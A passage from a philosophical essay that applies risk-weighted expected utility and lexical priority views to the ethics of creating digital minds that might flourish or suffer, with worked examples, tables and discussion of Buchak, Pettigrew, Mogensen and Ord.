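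The gamble has an expected value of 50 species, so someone who maximises expected value would take it. But Pettigrew thinks it is quite rational for Sheila to take the 49, because then she can't go home having seen nothing.

One might suspect that Sheila doesn't really value the hundredth species as much as the first. In the *Allais paradox*, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, no explanation of this kind works. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

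| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Suppose $0 has a value of 0. For someone who maximises expected value, preferring B to A means that an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and preferring C to D means the opposite. So no one can have both preferences and maximise expected value, however much the extra $4 million is worth to them.

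A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses: call the preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes (for example, by adding the regret of having turned down a guaranteed million), or give up expected value. Buchak takes the third. Her theory is meant to allow such preferences, though philosophers still dispute whether they are rational.

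### How the formula works

To calculate an act's REU, list its possible outcomes from worst to best and call their values u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Let P₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. Then:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The sum starts with the worst outcome, since the chooser is certain to get at least that much. Each later term adds the improvement from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight from the *risk function* r, which converts the probability of doing at least that well into a number between 0 and 1. The function has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it can't fall as the probability rises.

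If r leaves every probability unchanged, REU is the same as expected value. A risk-averse chooser has a *convex* risk function, one whose graph curves upwards, such as r(x) = x². With this function, an improvement with a 50% chance of happening gets a weight of only 0.25, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.01.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of taking a job at a start-up. The company might fail (20% chance, value 1), do moderately well (50%, value 4), do very well (29%, value 6) or be amazingly successful (1%, value 7). The expected value is 4.01. With r(x) = x², the REU is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.10. The small chance of amazing success adds only 0.0001, whereas under maximin it would add nothing.

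The same risk function produces the Allais preferences. If getting nothing has a value of 0, $1 million a value of 1 and $5 million a value of 2, gamble B has an REU of 1, slightly above 0.99 for A, and C has 0.02, above 0.012 for D. Moving from B to A introduces a 1% chance of getting nothing, and the chooser gives that chance about twice its usual weight because getting nothing is now the worst outcome. Moving from D to C only makes a likely bad outcome slightly more likely.

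With r(x) = x², a gamble's REU is the average utility of the worse result when the gamble is played twice independently. With r(x) = x³, it is the average utility of the worst result in three plays. This works because the chance that every play reaches a given utility is the chance that a single play does, squared for two plays and cubed for three.

### Risk aversion and diminishing value

People can also avoid gambles because each extra unit of something is worth less to them than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys the first several cups equally but is reluctant to give up a guaranteed cup for the chance of more. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. REU represents the first drinker's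 reason in the value of each cup and the second's in the risk function.

A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin shows that diminishing value alone is a poor explanation of ordinary caution. Suppose that, however rich or poor you were, you would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If you maximise expected value, you must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount of money, however large. REU doesn't have this consequence. Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(0.5) = 0.47 would refuse the smaller bet but would risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning $1,130.

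Someone could likewise avoid creating digital minds either because they are risk-averse or because they place little value on the upside. The person in the earlier example who set the upside B at only 5, because more happiness would add little to an already good world, can abstain without being risk-averse.

A risk-averse person might choose not to create digital minds while still valuing a flourishing digital population at 100. Another person might make the same choice but value that population at only 5. They would disagree if engineers could guarantee flourishing by giving up 20 units of value. The risk-averse person would accept because the net gain would be 80, while the other would decline because the result would be a net loss of 15.

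The downside, S, already includes any extra moral weight for suffering, so that weight isn't a reason to make r more convex as well.

### When creating beats abstaining

Neither Buchak nor Pettigrew uses REU to decide whether to create digital minds, but it is easy to apply to the original two-outcome example. Creating yields −S if the minds suffer and +B if they flourish, and p is the probability that they flourish. The chooser starts with −S and adds the improvement from −S to +B, weighted by r(p):

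REU of creating = −S + r(p) × (B + S)

Abstaining yields 0 for certain, so its REU is 0. Creating is therefore better when r(p) is greater than S / (B + S). If the upside and downside are equal, r(p) must be greater than one half. In that case, someone who maximises expected value, for whom r(p) is p, only needs the minds to be more likely to flourish than to suffer.

The verdict depends only on the ratio of S to B. If ten times as many minds would exist in both outcomes, S and B both grow tenfold and the verdict stays the same. Pettigrew makes this point about including artificial minds when evaluating humanity's future. The enormous numbers in debates about digital minds therefore don't by themselves make a risk-averse person more likely to abstain.

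To see how risk-averse someone must be to abstain, suppose their risk function is r(x) = x^k, where a higher k means more caution and k = 1 gives expected value. At a 90% chance of flourishing and equal stakes, abstaining is better only if k is above about 6.6. For whole-number values of k, r(0.9) equals the chance that the minds flourish in all of k independent trials, which is 53% for six trials and 48% for seven.

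A k of 6.6 is very cautious. Sheila would need a k of only about 1.03 to prefer the certainty of seeing 49 species to an even chance of seeing 100. With a k of 6.6, she would prefer the certainty of seeing two species to that same chance.

When flourishing is less likely, it takes much less caution to make abstaining the better choice. If the chance of flourishing is 60%, abstaining is better when k is above about 1.36. Someone with that k would choose 40 species for certain over a 50% chance of 100, which doesn't seem like a strange preference.

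As k grows, REU approaches maximin. For any p below 1, r(p) shrinks towards 0, so the REU of creating digital minds falls towards −S, the value of the worst outcome. If k is 100, both stakes are 100 and the chance of flourishing is 90%, r(p) is about 0.00003 and the REU of creating them is about −99.995.

But even this extreme chooser would create digital minds if the upside in this case were above about 3.8 million. Maximin would not recommend creating them however large the upside, because it corresponds to a risk function that equals 0 for every probability below 1, which gives no weight to anything better than the worst case.

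### How cautious a reasonable person can be

Buchak thinks maximin is unreasonable because it gives no weight to how good the better outcomes are. She distinguishes *prudence*, making sure bad outcomes aren't too bad or too likely, from *venturesomeness*, making sure good outcomes are very good. She thinks people can reasonably balance the two in many ways, but can't reasonably ignore either. In her example, someone chooses between a safe legal career and a musical career they would value ten times as much. She says it would be overly cautious to choose law if they had a 98% chance of succeeding in music.

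As a rough limit, she suggests that someone can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of an act's outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. At this limit, the better half gets one-sixth of the weight, so r(0.5) is 1/6, as Mogensen works out. In the power family, k is then about 2.58. Sheila would then take 17 species for certain over an even chance of 100.

Buchak calls these figures very speculative but notes that they roughly match the extra weight people gave to the worse-off half in a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes. The figures also allow for far more caution than most people show.

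*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Over the ten choices, the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100%. Someone who maximises expected winnings takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. In this experiment and versions with other payoffs, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% sought risk.

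If every dollar counts equally, a person at Buchak's limit would take the safer lottery seven times and would still refuse the riskier one when it offered a 70% chance of $3.85.

The next table gives the chance of flourishing above which creating digital minds is better than abstaining. The middle column uses k = 1.5, which Pettigrew describes as only moderately risk-averse. At that value, Sheila would take 36 species for certain over the even chance of 100, but would not take 35.

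| Stakes | Expected value | Moderately risk-averse (k = 1.5) | Near Buchak's limit (k ≈ 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S is ten times B | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| S equals B | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| B is ten times S | 9% | 20% | 40% |
| B is ten thousand times S | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

When the stakes are equal, a chooser near Buchak's limit requires about three-to-one odds in favour of flourishing before creating digital minds. In the original example, flourishing has a 90% chance, and the 10% chance of suffering gets about 24% of the weight, so creating digital minds has an REU of +52. This is well below its expected value of +80 but still positive.

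When suffering would be ten times as bad as flourishing would be good, the threshold rises from 91% to 96%, which cuts the highest acceptable chance of suffering by more than half, from 9% to less than 4%.

In the bottom row, where B is ten thousand times S, reasonable risk aversion raises the threshold nearly three-hundredfold, from one in ten thousand to about one in 35. This is less reckless than maximizing expected value, but a reasonably risk-averse person would still create digital minds even if the minds were very likely to suffer. With an upside that large, they can justify abstaining only if they are confident that the minds won't flourish.

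Buchak's limit fixes the risk function's value only at 0.5. The power family determines its other values, which affect the threshold. If someone gives every outcome in the worse half five times the weight of an equally likely outcome in the better half, the threshold for equal stakes is 70% instead of 76%. If they concentrate most of the extra weight on the worst 1% of outcomes, the threshold could be close to 100%, even though the worse half still gets five times the weight of the better half.

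Buchak doesn't say whether concentrating the weight like this is reasonable. Her climate example uses k = 2.5, which gives the worst 1% of outcomes only about 2.5% of the weight.

### When machines might not feel anything

The two-outcome condition assumes that the minds will either flourish or suffer. Adding a chance that they feel nothing can turn a positive REU negative, though it can't do this to a positive expected value.

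Suppose there is a 50% chance that machines can feel, and a 90% chance that they would flourish if they could. Creating digital minds then has a 5% chance of −100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of +100. Its expected value is +40, but for someone near Buchak's limit its REU is about +0.3. If the chance that machines can feel drops to 40%, the REU falls to about −3, so abstaining is better, although the expected value is still +32.

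This is because flourishing has become an unlikely best case, which a convex risk function discounts heavily, while suffering is still the worst case and gets more than double its usual weight. The effect is much stronger when both extremes are very improbable. So a risk-averse person can't ignore whether machines would be conscious and consider only whether conscious machines would be happy.

This assumes that creating insentient machines has no other benefits. If the machines did work worth 20 to humans whether or not they were sentient, all three outcomes would improve by 20, and so would the REU.

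### When abstaining is not completely safe

REU also counts making a catastrophe less likely as an improvement, which maximin doesn't. Buchak compares two climate policies. Under the industrious policy, future people face a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000, and otherwise get +500. Limiting emissions reduces the chance of the same catastrophe to 1%, but otherwise leaves future people at 0.

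Both policies have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. The industrious policy has the higher expected value for future people, −25 compared with −100. But with k = 2.5, its risk-weighted expected utility is about −764, compared with about −248 for limiting emissions, so a risk-averse future person would prefer to limit emissions.

A company or government deciding whether to abstain faces a similar choice if other developers might create suffering minds anyway. Suppose the risk of this is 10% and a partial ban would reduce it to 5%. Let the outcome be −100 if the minds exist and 0 if they don't. The ban then raises expected value by 5, and raises REU by about 11 for someone near Buchak's limit. Partial measures of the kind Saad describes are therefore worth more than twice as much to this person as to someone who maximises expected value.

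The remaining risk also makes abstaining less attractive compared with creating. If a 5% chance of −100 remains after abstaining, creating digital minds needs only a 73% chance of flourishing to be better, instead of 76%. (This assumes that creating them would replace the others' projects.)

### What a strongly risk-averse person must believe

Applying REU requires a value for p, but Metzinger thinks the risk is incalculable. Buchak leaves open how groups should choose when the probabilities are imprecise, but notes that different estimates may still lead to the same policy. Suppose the stakes are equal. If experts' estimates of p ranged from 40% to 70%, all of them would give someone near Buchak's limit a reason to abstain. If the estimates ranged from 60% to 95%, the experts would disagree about what this person should do.

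If the stakes are equal and the minds are certain to be sentient, a person near the limit would abstain only if they thought the minds had more than about a 24% chance of suffering. They wouldn't need to think suffering was more likely than flourishing.

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey leaned only slightly towards expecting digital minds to have positive welfare, which is compatible with a probability as low as 60%. At that probability, creating digital minds has an expected value of +20, but its REU is −47 for someone whose risk aversion is near Buchak's limit and −7 for a moderately risk-averse person.

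Someone who accepts the 90% chance of flourishing in the original example needs another reason to abstain. They could think that suffering would be at least 3.2 times as bad as flourishing would be good, whereas expected value requires a factor of nine. Or they could keep the stakes equal and think that machines are somewhat more likely to feel nothing than to feel something.

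## Why mild risk aversion can outweigh a likelier good future

If digital minds will either flourish or suffer and the stakes are equal, a moderately risk-averse person should create them only if the chance of flourishing is at least 63%. The requirement can be far stricter when both extremes are unlikely and an outcome in between is nearly certain. Pettigrew found this effect in a model of humanity's future where the best outcome is as good as the worst is bad, and a hundred times more likely. A moderately risk-averse person should still prefer humanity to die out soon in that model.

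### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew challenges *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent global priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. He measures the value of a future as its total human pleasure minus its total human pain. One unit is the value of one person living for a year with extraordinary pleasure.

| Future | Value | Probability |
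|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people at a time for a billion years, most of them flourishing | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but much shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: as many people for as long, most of them suffering | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

He gives the happy future a much higher probability than the miserable one because he grants the common longtermist expectation that human well-being will keep rising, as it has historically.

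A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion, so the Happy Future Fund also makes the miserable future slightly more likely.

Expected value strongly favours the Happy Future Fund. A donation to it adds about a billion units, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life. But under the risk function r(x) = x^k with k = 1.5, that donation lowers risk-weighted expected utility (REU) by about nine million units, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much. On these figures, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher once k exceeds about 1.41.

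Pettigrew offers this result as a challenge to longtermism. In *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post with a simpler version of the argument, he wrote that he didn't think we are obliged to hasten extinction, and that the task was to find where the argument goes wrong. His later paper leaves open whether there is a mistake and, if so, whether it lies in the longtermists' values or in their ethics.

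### How robust the result is

Pettigrew varies several of his assumptions. He set the chance of extinction at 1%, but forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at 2% in 2022, and Toby Ord puts it at one in six. For k of at least 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead whatever the chance of extinction, and even if the donation changes that chance by much more or much less than he assumed.

Art, science and other achievements might make the happy future better without making the miserable one comparably worse. At k = 1.5, the result still holds if these achievements make the happy future up to 2.5 times as valuable. At k = 1.6, it holds even with an eightfold increase.

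The result is more fragile if both charities also spend money to make good futures more likely relative to the miserable one. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund then quickly becomes the better choice. At k = 1.7, it does so only after the odds of the happy future against the miserable one improve almost tenfold, and at k = 2 even an eighteenfold improvement isn't enough.

The result is sensitive to the value of the mediocre future, which none of these checks changes. That value, 10¹¹, is equivalent to ten years of extraordinary happiness for ten billion people. If it were equivalent to seventy years, the Happy Future Fund would win at k = 1.5, even though seventy years is still tiny compared with the billion years of the happy future.

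Pettigrew also considers counting artificial minds. Few of them would exist if humanity died out within a century, so including them makes the good futures better and the miserable one worse but barely affects the value of extinction. He says this widens the gap in favour of the Quiet End Foundation. He also fears that humans might treat artificial minds as they treat livestock, whose average well-being has fallen sharply while their numbers have grown. The gap does widen if artificial minds multiply the value of the other three futures by similar amounts. But if the multiplier for the mediocre future were seven times the multiplier for the two extremes, the Happy Future Fund would rank higher at k = 1.5.

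### The same figures for digital minds

Pettigrew doesn't compare creating digital minds with abstaining, but his figures can be applied to that choice. Suppose creating them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of yielding +10¹⁹ and a 1 in 10 million chance of yielding −10¹⁹. Otherwise it yields 10¹¹, perhaps because the minds' lives are barely worth living. Abstaining yields 0.

The best outcome contributes +100 trillion units to the expected value, the worst −1 trillion and the middling one +0.1 trillion, so creating digital minds has an expected value of about +99 trillion. With r(x) = x^1.5, the three contributions become +0.3, −1.5 and +0.1 trillion, and the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is about −1.1 trillion. A moderately risk-averse person would therefore not create the minds, even though the best outcome is 99% likely if either extreme occurs.

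This happens because the power function shrinks small chances of the best outcome and enlarges small chances of the worst. If the best outcome has a small probability p, its weight is p^k. At k = 1.5, a chance of 1 in 100,000 shrinks to about 1 in 32 million. If the worst outcome has a small probability q, its weight is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is roughly kq. At the same k, a chance of 1 in 10 million grows to about 1.5 in 10 million. The worst outcome then has almost five times the weight of the best, although the best is 100 times as likely.

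When k = 2, only the worse of two independent plays counts. The best outcome therefore counts only if it comes up both times, a chance of 1 in 10 billion, while the worst outcome counts if it comes up at least once, a chance of about 2 in 10 million.

The person abstains mainly because they give almost no weight to the unlikely best outcome, and aversion to catastrophe is only a small part of the explanation. At k = 1.5, the best outcome loses more than 99% of the weight it would have in an expected-value calculation, while the worst outcome's weight rises by only 50%. Even if the worst outcome kept its ordinary weight, the total would still be negative, at about −0.6 trillion.

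The rarity of the extreme outcomes matters as much as the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the best outcome remains a hundred times likelier than the worst, but both become more likely. The same moderately risk-averse person chooses to create digital minds once the chance of the best outcome exceeds about 1 in 4,400.

The simpler argument in the Cardiff University post shows the same sensitivity. It has three outcomes: painless extinction, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable ones. The Happy Future Fund makes the happy lives likelier by 0.0002 percentage points and the miserable ones likelier by 0.0001 percentage points, while the Quiet End Foundation lowers both chances by 0.0001 percentage points. The post claims that even slightly risk-averse donors will choose the Quiet End Foundation. For the power family, whether they do depends on how likely the happy lives were initially.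 If their chance is 1 in 1,000 and the miserable lives are much less likely, a k of 1.06 is enough. If the chances are 50% and 10%, k has to exceed about 1.69.

Some philosophers object to expected value because very unlikely outcomes can determine which option it favours. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) calls this problem "fanaticism". In this example, expected value favours creating digital minds because of an outcome with a chance of 1 in 100,000. But the risk-averse person decides against creating them because of an outcome a hundred times less likely. Someone who ignored every outcome with a chance below one in a million would ignore the worst outcome but still count the best, and so would create the minds.

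### Risk functions that agree about birds but not about digital minds

Pettigrew calls k = 1.5 moderate because of how it handles ordinary gambles. With this value, the birdwatcher Sheila would accept seeing 72 new species for certain instead of an 80% chance of seeing 100, or 4 for certain instead of a 10% chance of seeing 100. These choices seem sensible, but they are weak evidence that k = 1.5 is also moderate for chances of 1 in 100,000.

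Consider a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 30 million. The gamble saves 300 lives on average, yet someone who values every life equally and has k = 1.5 would save the one. That is hard to describe as moderate. (They would take the gamble if it might save 32 million.)

Pettigrew tests only power functions, and other convex functions weight rare outcomes differently. One example is r(x) = x / (5 − 4x), which divides by five the odds of doing at least a certain amount of good. Even odds become odds of one to five, so r(0.5) is 1/6, which is Buchak's limit. Sheila would therefore treat an even chance of 100 species the same way under this function as under the power function with k ≈ 2.58.

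But this function divides a small chance of the best outcome by at most five and multiplies a small chance of the worst by at most five. The table shows what each outcome contributes to the value of creating digital minds, in trillions of units.

| Risk function | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Middling outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(x) = x (expected value) | +100 | −1 | +0.1 | +99.1 |
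| r(x) = x^1.5 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| r(x) = x^2.58 | almost 0 | −2.6 | +0.1 | −2.5 |
| r(x) = x / (5 − 4x) | +20 | −5 | +0.1 | +15.1 |

The last function favours creating digital minds, even though it is much more cautious than x^1.5 about an even chance and gives the worst outcome more weight than either power function does. Its verdict differs because it doesn't reduce the weight of the best outcome to almost nothing.

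This function is more risk-averse than x^2.58 in the original example and less risk-averse in the gamble with rare extremes. In the original example, creating digital minds has an REU of +29 under this function, compared with +52 under the power function. With equal stakes and no middling outcome, this function requires an 83% chance of flourishing, compared with 76% under the power function.

The shape of the function can also favour abstaining. Suppose someone evaluates a gamble by giving 99.99% of the weight to its expected value and 0.01% to the value of its worst outcome. This corresponds to r(x) = 0.9999x for every probability x below 1. (Pettigrew requires r to be continuous, but a function that rose very steeply just before 1 would give almost the same results.) In everyday choices, this person would act almost exactly like someone who maximises expected value, but they would assign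 creating digital minds a value of about −900 trillion.

This person does abstain because of the catastrophe. But the extra 0.01% weight on the worst outcome stays the same however unlikely that outcome is. With stakes this large, they would therefore abstain even if its chance were one in a trillion, so even a small element of maximin reproduces its main defect.

The case for helping insects, which are very numerous but relatively unlikely to be sentient, also depends on the kind of risk aversion. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports that one kind strengthens the case for helping insects, compared with chickens or humans, while two other kinds weaken it. So we can't tell whether someone would create digital minds just from knowing that they are risk-averse about them. It also depends on how they treat very small probabilities, and we can infer little about that from their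 ordinary choices.

### Making the worst outcome less likely

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply to Pettigrew that someone who dreads a long miserable future could, instead of abstaining, work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of that future equally, one that makes good or mediocre futures likelier is better than one that makes extinction likelier. This is true whatever one's attitude to risk, because the worst outcome is equally likely either way and what replaces it is better.

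The point also applies to safeguards for digital minds. In the original example, suppose a safeguard would make the minds flourish in half of the cases in which they would otherwise suffer. Alternatively, an inspector could detect the same cases in advance and cancel the project, giving those cases a value of 0. Either measure cuts the chance of suffering from 10% to 5%. For someone near Buchak's limit (k ≈ 2.58), the inspector raises the REU of creating digital minds from +52 to +64, and the safeguard raises it to +75.

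However, this doesn't show that safeguards are better than abstaining. The comparison is between equal reductions in the chance of the worst outcome, and a safeguard may remove only part of a risk that abstaining would remove completely. With Pettigrew's figures and k = 1.5, safeguards would have to eliminate about 72% of the risk for creating digital minds to be better than abstaining. At k ≈ 2.58, they would have to eliminate about 96%. Under r(x) = x / (5 − 4x), creating digital minds is better even without safeguards.

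No trial could measure whether a safeguard met the standard of removing 72% of the risk, because that would only reduce it from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 36 million. To justify the 72% figure, a developer would need a good enough theory of what makes digital minds suffer.

Research on safeguards may also be dangerous. The Cardiff University post compares research on AI safety to experiments in which virologists engineer more dangerous viruses to learn how to protect people from them. The viruses might escape, and the results might help someone who wants to cause harm. Similarly, an exact account of which internal states feel terrible would help engineers avoid those states, but it would also help a sadist or extortionist produce them.

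Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that trying to hasten extinction could make a miserable future more likely. Too many people want children for humanity to die out voluntarily, so extinction would realistically have to come from something like war or runaway climate change, which causes misery even when it doesn't kill everyone. This objection is much weaker against choosing not to create digital minds. A company can decide not to build a system without anyone dying, although a badly enforced ban might push developers into secrecy. Someone who finds Pettigrew's conclusion about extinction monstrous could therefore still accept the same reasoning about digital minds.

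*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. A risk-averse donor who didn't know whether a ban or better safeguards would work could therefore support both.

### A ban that might not work

REU has the odd consequence that a ban that may fail can be worse than no ban, even when a successful ban would be better. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a second planet, where civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia (+100) and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia (−100). With r(x) = x², that gamble has an REU of −2, so preventing it, which yields 0, would be better. Humanity will die out either way, but it can do so now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of giving it the power to prevent civilisation on the other planet. Dying out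 now leaves the gamble in place, with an REU of −2, while waiting has an REU of −15.5.

The same numbers could apply to another country's plan to create digital minds. Someone with this risk function would welcome a treaty that was certain to stop the plan, but would prefer no treaty to one with an even chance of stopping it. The uncertain treaty halves the chance of flourishing from 70% to 35%, which cuts its weight by about three quarters, from 49% to about 12%. It also halves the chance of suffering from 30% to 15%, but the weight of suffering falls by less than half, from 51% to about 28%.

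Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find their version puzzling, because being able to prevent an unacceptable gamble should be worth having. They leave open whether this is reason enough to reject the theory. For digital minds, the same attitude to risk can favour a reliable global ban and oppose an unreliable one. The problem arises only because the treaty might prevent flourishing. If the other country's minds could only suffer or feel nothing, any reduction in the chance of suffering would be an improvement.

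### When abstaining would still win

The figures borrowed from Pettigrew help the case for creating digital minds by making the best outcome a hundred times likelier than the worst. Under r(x) = x / (5 − 4x), rare extremes of equal size favour creating digital minds only if the best is more than about 25 times likelier than the worst, leaving aside any help from the middling outcome. If the chance of the worst were 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the best would be only ten times likelier. Creating digital minds would then have an expected value of +90 trillion but an REU of about −30 trillion, and both this function and the power functions would favour abstaining.

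Few people could defend odds of 25 to 1. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey leaned only slightly towards expecting digital minds to have positive welfare, although the survey asked about their overall welfare, not the extremes.

Creating digital minds is harder to justify under the power function with k = 1.5. With the other figures unchanged, creating them would be better only if the best outcome were either about 360 times likelier than the worst or about 4.4 times as good as the worst is bad.

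A much smaller change to the middling outcome would also make creating digital minds better at k = 1.5: raising its value from 0.1 trillion units to about 1.2 trillion. Digital minds could provide the extra value by benefiting humans. If they gave ten billion people an extra tenth of a unit of well-being each per year, this would take about 1,100 years, a short time in a future that might last a billion years. But these benefits would count in favour of creating digital minds only if unconscious machines couldn't provide them.

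The middling outcome might instead be bad. Digital minds could spend their lives in mild frustration without anyone intending or noticing it. Suppose this is nearly certain and amounts to −20 trillion units, which is only two-millionths as bad as the worst outcome. Creating digital minds still has an expected value of about +79 trillion because of the 1 in 100,000 chance of a triumph. But its REU is about −5 trillion under r(x) = x / (5 − 4x) and about −21 trillion at k = 1.5. Risk-averse people with very different attitudes to small probabilities can therefore agree to abstain, mainly because of the mild suffering they expect.

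## Lexical priority for preventing extreme suffering

Under risk-weighted expected utility, a large enough upside can justify creating digital minds if they have some chance of flourishing. Some people think the worst suffering is too bad for any upside to justify. Tomasik describes how attackers in 1980s South Africa would put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it alight, and the victim might take twenty minutes to die. He feels strongly that no amount of happiness could make up for an experience like that.

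Philosophers call such views *lexical* because they rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Outcomes are compared first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and happiness matters only if they are equal in that respect.

Defenders of a lexical view can give priority only to suffering beyond some threshold, which avoids a problem Ord raises in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. Ord imagines a utopia where somebody pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose. If even the mildest pain had lexical priority, it would be right to destroy nearly everything good in this utopia to prevent the prick. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives a precise version of the threshold view, on which there is a kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one to a population makes things worse, however many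 happy lives come with it and however happy they are. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, mentions a weaker version, on which a future with enough lifetimes of torture is bad whatever else it contains.

### What the ranking settles by itself

Mogensen's definition ranks outcomes. It doesn't include a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain, and he stresses that what anyone ought to do doesn't follow from the definition alone.

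The original example has three outcomes: the minds flourish, the minds suffer, or there are no minds. Someone with a lexical view ranks these in the same order as someone without one, so the view can affect the choice only through a further rule about probabilities.

Lexical priority matters more directly if even the good outcome includes some extreme suffering. Suppose that, of a trillion digital minds, a thousand would malfunction and live in torment while the rest flourished. On Mogensen's definition, this future is worse than one without digital minds, although 99.9999999% of the minds are happy. If this is the best outcome that creating them could achieve, abstaining has the better outcome in both states, and we don't need a rule about risk to choose it.

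### Reasons to accept the ranking

Lexical views draw some of their appeal from stories such as Ursula K. Le Guin's about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Most citizens accept this, but a few walk away. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld takes a similar case by William James to support the idea that no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering.

Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because it is wrong to use the child for other people's benefit. He imagines a variant in which the child lives in a distant country and her misery does not produce the city's happiness, but helping her would destroy that happiness. He then no longer feels that the citizens should give up their happiness, though Mayerfeld says his own reaction does not change in this sort of case. If Mogensen is right, the story counts much more strongly against making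 copies of Emma suffer in tests that benefit later users than against creating a population in which a few minds suffer through malfunction.

Mogensen also derives the lexical view from two premises that he finds plausible, though he doesn't claim we should accept the result. One is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living. The other is that enough of these barely bad lives would outweigh any number of happy ones.

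He assumes that the value of adding a life doesn't depend on which other lives exist. This implies that even one life of agony is worse than any number of barely bad lives. If one life of agony were no worse than a million barely bad lives, ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten billion million barely bad lives, which contradicts the premise about agony.

Suppose creating digital minds would produce a trillion happy lives and one life of agony. Some number of barely bad lives would outweigh the trillion happy ones. The life of agony is worse than all those barely bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy lives too.

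Rejecting either premise has an unwelcome implication. If we reject the premise about agony, a huge number of digital minds with lives just below neutral might be worse than ten billion in constant agony. If we reject the other premise, some lives could be so good that creating them would justify also creating any number of slightly miserable minds.

Accepting the conclusion also creates a problem. It seems to make human extinction desirable, because some future people will almost certainly live terrible lives. Mogensen suggests that the threshold might be so low that we can't be confident anyone will ever fall below it. He adds that we may have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the future would be. Those reasons needn't apply to digital minds, so someone could consistently want humanity to continue and digital minds never to exist.

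### The sequence argument

One of the most common objections to lexical views is the *sequence argument*. Ord's version compares agony with milder and milder pains, and then with happiness. It needs roughly these premises:

1. Between extreme agony and a pinprick there is a long series of intensities, each barely different from the next.
2. However many minds suffer at one intensity, some larger number of minds suffering at the next intensity down would be worse.
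3. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
4. Enough happiness can outweigh any number of pinpricks.

Suppose that a hundred steps separate agony from a pinprick, and that suffering one step milder is always worse if ten times as many minds endure it. Ten million minds just short of agony are then worse than a million in agony, a hundred million one step milder are worse still, and so on. After the last step, 10¹⁰⁶ minds with pinpricks are worse than the million in agony. Since enough happiness could outweigh all those pinpricks, it could also outweigh the agony.

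To resist this, a defender has to say where the reasoning fails. Ord considers whether, at some point, a slight increase in intensity might make suffering infinitely worse, or one more pinprick might make things infinitely worse. He also considers whether the value of happiness might have a limit, so that beyond some point no further happiness could improve the world by even a small fixed amount. Ord finds all of these very unintuitive, but he can imagine someone accepting one of them.

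He also distrusts the intuition behind lexical views, because people find it hard to feel differently about a million sufferers than about a billion. In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, Vinding (2022) responds to this "scope neglect" point with an opposite failing, intensity neglect, arguing that if we can't grasp huge numbers, we may not grasp extreme agony either.

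### Replies to the sequence argument

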